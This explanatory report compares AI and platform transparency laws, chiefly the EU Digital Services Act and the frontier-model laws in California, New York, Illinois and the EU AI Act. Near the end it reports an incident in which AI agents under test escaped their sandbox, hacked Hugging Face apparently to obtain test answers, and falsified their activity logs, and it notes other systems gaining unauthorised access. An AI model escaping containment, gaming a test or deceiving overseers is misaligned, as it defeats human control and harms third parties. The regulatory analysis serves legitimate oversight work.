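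The Illinois law's reporting requirements are less developed. Employers must tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on what the notice must contain. Illinois also doesn't require employers to calculate or publish impact ratios, so a rejected applicant with a good case may lack the figures to prove it.

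## Reporting, audit and data access under Europe's platform law

Employers in New York City can largely decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them, but large online platforms in Europe have much less room to do that. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. The European Commission designates these services by name and supervises them itself. Each one must assess its risks, pay for an independent audit, publish a database of its advertisements and give data to researchers, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can fine a service that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

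Some companies have sued to get off the list. Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, and the porn site Stripchat lost in October 2026. But the list is public, so a missing report from a designated service is plainly a breach.

The DSA therefore has some version of nearly every element needed to connect a report to an enforceable standard. The weakest element is the threshold, because the DSA rarely specifies what level of harm is unacceptable.

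### What the services publish

Online platforms must publish transparency reports on how they moderate content, and the largest must do so twice a year. The reports include how many notices of illegal content the company received, how quickly it acted on them, and the error rate of its automated moderation. At first each company designed its own report. The Commission then imposed a common template, and the first reports to use it came out in early 2026. Readers can now compare platforms much more easily than when reports were voluntary, though no error rate is unlawful in itself.

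The yearly risk assessments are much looser, and the company chooses the evidence. A service must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, meaning broad harms such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections or danger to children, then take steps to reduce them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found the documents so long and legalistic that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool for them.

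TikTok reported in its 2026 assessment that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of such videos if it carried 80 million of them, but only a quarter if it carried 300 million.

X's assessment has a different weakness. The company acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but discussed this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating X over sexual images made with Grok, its built-in chatbot.

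### How auditors grade the platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. For each duty, the auditor concludes that the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion doesn't show how many duties a platform failed. A platform whose overall opinion is not "positive" has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

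The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Large accountancy firms, including EY, KPMG and Deloitte, did much of the auditing. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a small AI assurance company, audited Wikipedia.

Critics complained that these auditors had to invent their own criteria. The DSA requires steps against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and platforms must handle notices of illegal content in a "timely" way. If a platform typically takes 30 hours to deal with a notice, an auditor who defines timely as within 24 hours will fail it, while one who allows 48 hours will pass it. Even if both auditors work carefully, differences between their grades will reflect their criteria more than the platforms' performance.

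In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how platforms should protect minors, and most companies' 2026 reports compare their own practices with those guidelines. Meta reported that it had "fully integrated" them. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

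An auditor will sometimes fail the client that pays it, at least when it can point to an official text. However, Pornhub had received the same negative verdict a year earlier and hadn't changed its position. A negative verdict carries no penalty of its own, so the Commission has to bring a separate case to impose one.

### One request for TikTok's data

Article 40 of the DSA also lets officially vetted researchers obtain data that a platform doesn't publish, if they need it to study systemic risks. The *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers can ask for data on which posts individual users saw, how the platform personalised its recommendations, and what happened when it tested a new feature before launch. The test data would be especially useful because experiments can show whether a feature causes harm.

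In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's attempt to get data from TikTok. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, suspected that hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted records of user-reported posts, TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, and public posts that its research tool did not reliably supply.

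The applicants submitted their request to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the official portal opened. Applicants can go to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, but the Dutch regulator could only give an opinion. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had the power to decide because TikTok, like most of the largest platforms, has its EU base in Ireland.

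The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, partly because they had sent documents in a language the Irish authority does not use. They had also given too little evidence of their independence from commercial interests, data security, need for this data over this period, and what they would publish.

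The Irish regulator rejected Goanta and Iamnitchi's data access application in February 2026, and they mostly blame themselves. They had written something like a grant application, when they needed a legal file prepared with their universities' lawyers and security staff. They had also applied before much of the official guidance existed. The regulator published its own guidance the same month it rejected them, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson.

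If the application had succeeded, the regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" with a deadline and a method for providing the data, and published a summary. TikTok could then have asked for changes on only two grounds: that it didn't have access to the data, for instance because they were encrypted or didn't exist, or that handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. A platform can't automatically refuse a request because of its commercial interests, though they can justify a safer way of sharing the data.

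If TikTok disagreed with the regulator's answer, it could have requested mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and either side can withdraw. If they don't reach an agreement, the regulator's decision stands, although the parties can go to court at any point.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
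| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

Together these steps take nearly eight months, even without an extension or lawsuit. The platform then either sends the data to the researchers or lets them work on it inside a secure computing environment that the data never leave. It must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and it can't ban standard analysis software unless the reasoned request allows it to. These rules are sensible because a platform could otherwise comply by handing over a table that nobody can interpret.

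A researcher still has to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, describes the catalogues so far as superficial. The law also does not define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised, ready-made datasets, which are of little use to someone who wants to read internal guidelines.

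### How many requests have succeeded

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). On 16 September, Bruns reported that the regulators had approved none. By then, the basic limit of 80 working days had run out, or nearly run out, for all 49.

Some of this is normal for a new procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that regulators are short of resources and poor applications slow the process for everyone. But almost eleven months after the portal opened, no vetted researcher had used it to obtain internal data. Apart from the regulators, the only outsiders with a legal right to look inside these companies were still the auditors the companies had hired.

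Since 2023, researchers have had a simpler route to data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. They need it because they can't copy millions of posts by hand. The platform decides who qualifies, and approval rates vary widely. Bruns cites a tracker, based on researchers' own reports, in which X rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three-quarters.

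### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, its advertising database was unreliable and opaque, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The last two are failures of transparency, so this is a rare case of a regulator punishing a technology company for disclosing too little.

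The reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on a committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision as evidence of what they called censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analyse it in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. They both work for organisations that campaign for or study researcher access, but the details they report come from the Commission's file.

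For the first five months of the data access duty, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time. X sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point, then rejected the application over a different one. It could take over a month to reply, but required applicants to answer within two weeks.

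The Commission attributed €40 million of the fine to this breach. X was selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month, so about 760 research teams would have to pay for a full year to cover that amount. This is far more than X could plausibly have made by selling data to the researchers it turned away, but a company that mainly wants to avoid scrutiny may still find the fine worth paying.

The decision also made a vague duty much more specific. The DSA requires access to public data "without undue delay" but doesn't mention price, nationality or automated collection. According to the Commission, a platform may not charge qualified researchers, reject them because they live outside the EU or lack a university post, or use its terms of service to stop them from collecting public data with their own software. Lawyers at other platforms can fairly easily check whether their own companies comply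 with these rules.

X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the problems with researcher access. X and its owner, Elon Musk, have also asked the General Court to annul the decision, the first challenge to a DSA penalty to reach that court. On 24 September the US government applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). It objects that the Commission is acting beyond its territory and that it treated X, Musk and his unrelated companies as one unit. These arguments concern who should pay and how far EU law extends, rather than how X treated researchers. The Commission told the Associated Press that it would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). If the Commission loses, the more exact rules on researcher access may be lost too.

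In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. A preliminary finding isn't a decision, and a company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments. TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising database this way in December 2025. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted commitments from Meta a year later, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

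### When a poor report is itself an offence

The two largest fines so far went to online marketplaces, and both concerned how they had handled risk.

| Date | Company | Fine | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | €120 million | Deceptive checkmarks, poor advertising database, obstructed researchers |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million | Inadequate risk assessment |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products |

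The European Commission fined Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it found that the company's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). British companies can publish equally generic statements on modern slavery without facing such a penalty. The DSA differs because it requires companies to assess their risks diligently, so a careless assessment breaks the law even if the company files it on time.

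The AliExpress case went further because the company must also "mitigate" its risks. Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026) reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in product safety.

Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, sees a wider pattern in the Commission's enforcement. The Commission called Meta's assessment of how many children under 13 use Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence. It also seems to be treating its guidelines on minors as a practical benchmark. In preliminary findings against Pornhub and three other porn sites, it objected that they only asked visitors to declare their age.

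Disclosure under the DSA has therefore led to firmer rules, but mostly through individual cases and official guidance. The guidelines are not binding, yet a platform that ignores them now risks a bad audit and an investigation. The Commission has also begun to challenge how products work. It has objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, and in November 2026 it told TikTok to change its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Neither the guidance nor the cases set a numerical limit, so a platform can't work out in advance how addictive a feed may lawfully be, and it may find out only from a decision against a competitor.

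The main evidence came from outside the companies' reports. In the Temu case the Commission used mystery shoppers, who found illegal goods on the site, and in the X case it used internal documents and the experiences of more than 20 researchers and experts. The reports mattered because they committed each company to a written account that investigators could show to be inadequate. A regulator without the staff to investigate would have got much less from the same reports.

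The process is also slow. After its fine in May 2026, Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide and set a timetable, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Any improvement would therefore begin around the end of 2026, two years after the period the faulty assessment covered.

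### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA has no category for AI chatbots, but in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it now searches the web. The duties start four months after designation, so OpenAI's first risk assessment is due around the end of 2026. Its first audit report will probably not appear until at least a year after that.

Treating ChatGPT as a search engine is a little awkward, because someone who asks it for advice on a divorce is not really searching. But the duty to assess risks covers the service's design, functioning and use, which should be broad enough to include harms unrelated to search results. Google's 2026 assessments already include the risks that people with suicidal thoughts will turn to AI and that users will form unhealthy attachments to chatbots. A rival chatbot that has too few European users, or that doesn't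 search the web, could remain outside these rules and be subject only to the EU's separate AI Act.

The designation also gives vetted researchers a legal route to ChatGPT's internal data. They have such a route for very few other AI products. Some of the 49 applications already concerned AI features on other platforms. OpenAI's European base is in Ireland, so requests for ChatGPT data will join the same queue as requests for TikTok data.

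## Reporting laws for the most advanced AI models

Europe's platform law covers ChatGPT only as a search engine, but other laws apply to the underlying models, whatever products companies build on them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027, and the EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. All of these laws require developers to describe how they handle severe risks, but none sets a numerical limit on those risks. Their effect therefore depends on what companies promise and who can check that they keep those promises.

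### Who has to report

The three state laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

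The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would not meet this definition, however many people it harmed in total.

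It's hard to say how many companies this covers. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, because developers rarely publish their computing totals. Anthropic has also treated itself as covered, though none of its models is among those three. States therefore have to rely largely on developers to identify themselves. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

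The AI Act's strictest duties start at models trained with 10^25 operations, and the European Commission's AI Office can extend them to smaller models it considers dangerous enough. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also covers a wider list of risks, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
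|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or adopted | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 | Act 2024, code July 2025 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement powers August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations from companies with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Models above 10^25 operations, or ones the AI Office designates |
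| Published | Framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Government only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full framework, model reports, technical documentation, incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
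| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | No yearly audit; the code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe it has. In California, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident.

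New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it follows California's law much more closely (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July.

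The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's is $600 million. The state laws also penalise only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the threshold must report critical incidents, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for failing to do so.

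### What the public reads and what only the state sees

The main public document in the three states is the frontier framework, the developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds the developer uses to decide that a model might be dangerous, the precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. New York requires slightly more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas in California it must describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

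Neither wording requires a developer's disclosed practices to be adequate. A California State Assembly analysis acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It can include all of this in the system card it would have published anyway. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep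 the full version for five years.

The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, receives the reports on internal use. These reports matter because companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes, without specifying how thorough the assessment must be. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The public gets an anonymised yearly overview of incidents, the first of which is due in January 2027.

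Under the EU's code of practice, a developer gives the AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each of its most advanced models. The developer publishes only summaries of these, and only where publication helps reduce the risk. American readers therefore see more of a company's formal promises than the EU guarantees, though the AI Office receives more of the evidence behind them.

### How a company's own plan becomes binding

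Two clauses in SB 53 do the most to make developers' disclosures enforceable, and New York and Illinois copied both. The first requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. The second prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

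Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside security test done before it releases any model that completes more than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks. If its new model completes 25% and the company releases it without the test, the company has broken the law, even though the 20% threshold isn't in any statute. If it then claims in its transparency report that the test took place, it has committed a second violation. The company has in effect written its own performance standard, which a court could enforce.

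The company can also change that standard, for example by raising the figure to 30%, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The text doesn't require it to publish the change before relying on it, so customers might already be using the model when the public learns of the new figure. The company could also have avoided naming a figure at all. The clause therefore makes it easier to penalise a developer that breaks an exact promise than one that promises only to "take appropriate measures".

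KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near certain danger levels. It is hard to show that the law is responsible, because competition could explain the change at least as well as fear of a $1 million fine.

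In California, employees will often be the ones to notice a breach, since no outsider has a right to inspect the company. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on the company's response. These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who discovers a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

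Only the state attorney general can sue. An outside group that finds a broken promise can publicise it and hope that the state acts.

### The audit that California dropped and Illinois adopted

In July 2025, lawmakers amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. New York also dropped an audit requirement from an earlier version of its bill. CSIS attributes both removals to industry opposition. As passed, SB 53 requires developers to report only how far outsiders took part, so a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

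Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, under which each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the published documents, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

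The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any significant deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state is also entitled to see the report only "with redactions", so the officials who decide whether to sue may know less than the auditor.

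This could solve part of the problem with the 20% example, because an auditor with the test records would see that the model scored 25% and that nobody ran the outside test. But the audit covers compliance with the law's framework and reporting section, which sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get a clean report every year. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and access to technical experts but does not otherwise specify who counts as competent, a question that California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address.

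Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate in all of them. If so, the Illinois audit will give outsiders in every state their first regular check on these frameworks, starting no earlier than 2028.

### Europe's duties and the AI Office's powers

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, protect it against theft and attack, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if more than 10^25 operations were used in training it.

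The Act describes these extra duties only in broad terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies, academics and campaigners, and signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office that it meets its duties in some other way.

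Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and not release a model that exceeds it. The companies set that level themselves, much as they do in California. They are also supposed to bring in outside evaluators, but can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified experts. Companies objected that even this requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

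Europe differs in what its regulator can do about a weak answer. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers can face fines for refusing to provide information or access, as they can for breaching the main duties. In the 20% example, the office could ask why the company had raised its threshold to 30%, object to its explanation and rerun the cyberattack tasks.

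These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There is too little public evidence to judge how well the office is using these powers, partly because it usually requests documents and negotiates with companies in private. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening its platform-law case in December 2023, so a large fine against a model developer within four months would have been very quick.

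### Two laws with a different reach

California's training-data law, AB 2013, also took effect in January 2026. It has no computing or revenue threshold, so it covers many more developers of generative AI than SB 53. However, it has the gaps in content and enforcement that Shen, Liu and colleagues identified.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Most of the Act's other duties concern labelling AI-generated material and managing "high-impact" uses such as medicine and lending.

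### The first year in California

SB 53 mostly made compulsory what the largest developers already did. According to its preamble, they had voluntarily published frameworks, though not always consistently. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all had some version online before the law took effect. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. This is a sensible way to separate duties from aspirations, but the state may be unable to enforce the company's most ambitious promises.

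The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks got its first public test within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't, and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

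The Midas Project disagreed, according to Fortune (2026), arguing that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, essentially that a company choose a safety plan and be honest about it.

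The dispute is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes disclosure can lead to enforcement. Before 2026 a company could break such a promise without legal consequences. Now an outsider could compare two public documents and identify a possible offence within days. But OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its model met the conditions. An auditor might have settled the question of autonomy by looking at the test results, which the Midas Project had no right to see.

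Companies' own thresholds sometimes restrain them. Fortune (2026) reported that by late August 2026 OpenAI had said its coming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The pause came just after a much more serious failure. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and announced the pause, so this is evidence that a framework can affect conduct, but not that the law caused this effect.

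### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

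Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

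SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises; a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or a model deceives its developer under certain conditions. Nobody died or was physically injured in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for deception in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it uncertain whether each was met. Later findings make the case that the first condition was met look stronger.

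| Condition | Reason to think the attack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | The agents got past their restrictions, and outside investigators later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
| This happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception | OpenAI had removed the filters and told the models to attack |
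| It demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk | Unsupervised cyberattacks are one of the law's listed routes to catastrophe | The actual harm was very far from 50 casualties or $1 billion |

The law excludes only tests meant to provoke the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED reads it more broadly, as excluding the whole incident because it began in a safety test. The third condition is the hardest to satisfy, as Arnold and Llerena also thought.

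On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary data breach but less convincing for an attack in which hundreds of agents escaped a company's control and broke into another firm, because lawmakers had named both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control in the law's preamble.

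New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. The EU's code fits the case somewhat better because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

The public might also have learned less from a mandatory report than it did from OpenAI. SB 53 requires the date, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI would have had up to 15 days after discovery to send this to the state in confidence, and the public would eventually have seen it only as part of an anonymised total. Instead, OpenAI published an account five days after Hugging Face's announcement and later gave outside investigators access, on terms that kept them from judging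 its safeguards.

Companies decide what to include in voluntary accounts and whether to publish them at all. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed unauthorised access by their own systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not made public. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. Other developers have reported nothing similar, and no regulator can tell whether that is because nothing happened. The same uncertainty applies to New York employers that post no bias audit. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

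### What the state did instead, and what could change

California's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, though the allegation sounds close to what SB 53 bans as misleading statements. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services any power to demand documents or question staff, so the agency has no way under that law to follow up on the incident reports it receives.

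State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have been easier to apply because a model acting autonomously without a user's request could count as an incident, even without proof of deception. But the incident also had to increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that this one didn't. The bill's yearly audits might have made more difference if an auditor had examined the sandbox or the monitoring before July.

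Arnold and Llerena would make the trigger much simpler by having developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure. They argue that a law can cover a broad range of events when the report is short, and should reserve narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. Investigators can often determine whether an incident involved deception, or signals a greater risk to the public, only after they have received a report.

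OpenAI, which fought SB 1047, now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would take another act of the legislature, whereas New York may be able to move faster. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by the large developers it oversees, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the regulator may add reporting requirements by rule. The office could use that power from January 2027 to require reports of escapes and unauthorised access even when nobody gets hurt.

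## How much access an audit needs

From 2028, Illinois will entitle auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary", and the EU's code of practice already calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Neither text lists what an auditor must be able to see or do. The access needed depends on what the auditor has to establish. Recalculating a lender's 7.4% figure requires little more than the applicants' files, but showing that a model can't help with a cyberattack requires far more access.

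### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into types. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and look at its outputs. That is enough to run a set of test questions or search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result. The auditor can use gradients to calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to see what behaviors emerge.

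Outside-the-box access covers material other than the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Other types of access don't automatically include it. For example, an auditor with all the model's weights still can't tell from them which test results the developer left out of its report.

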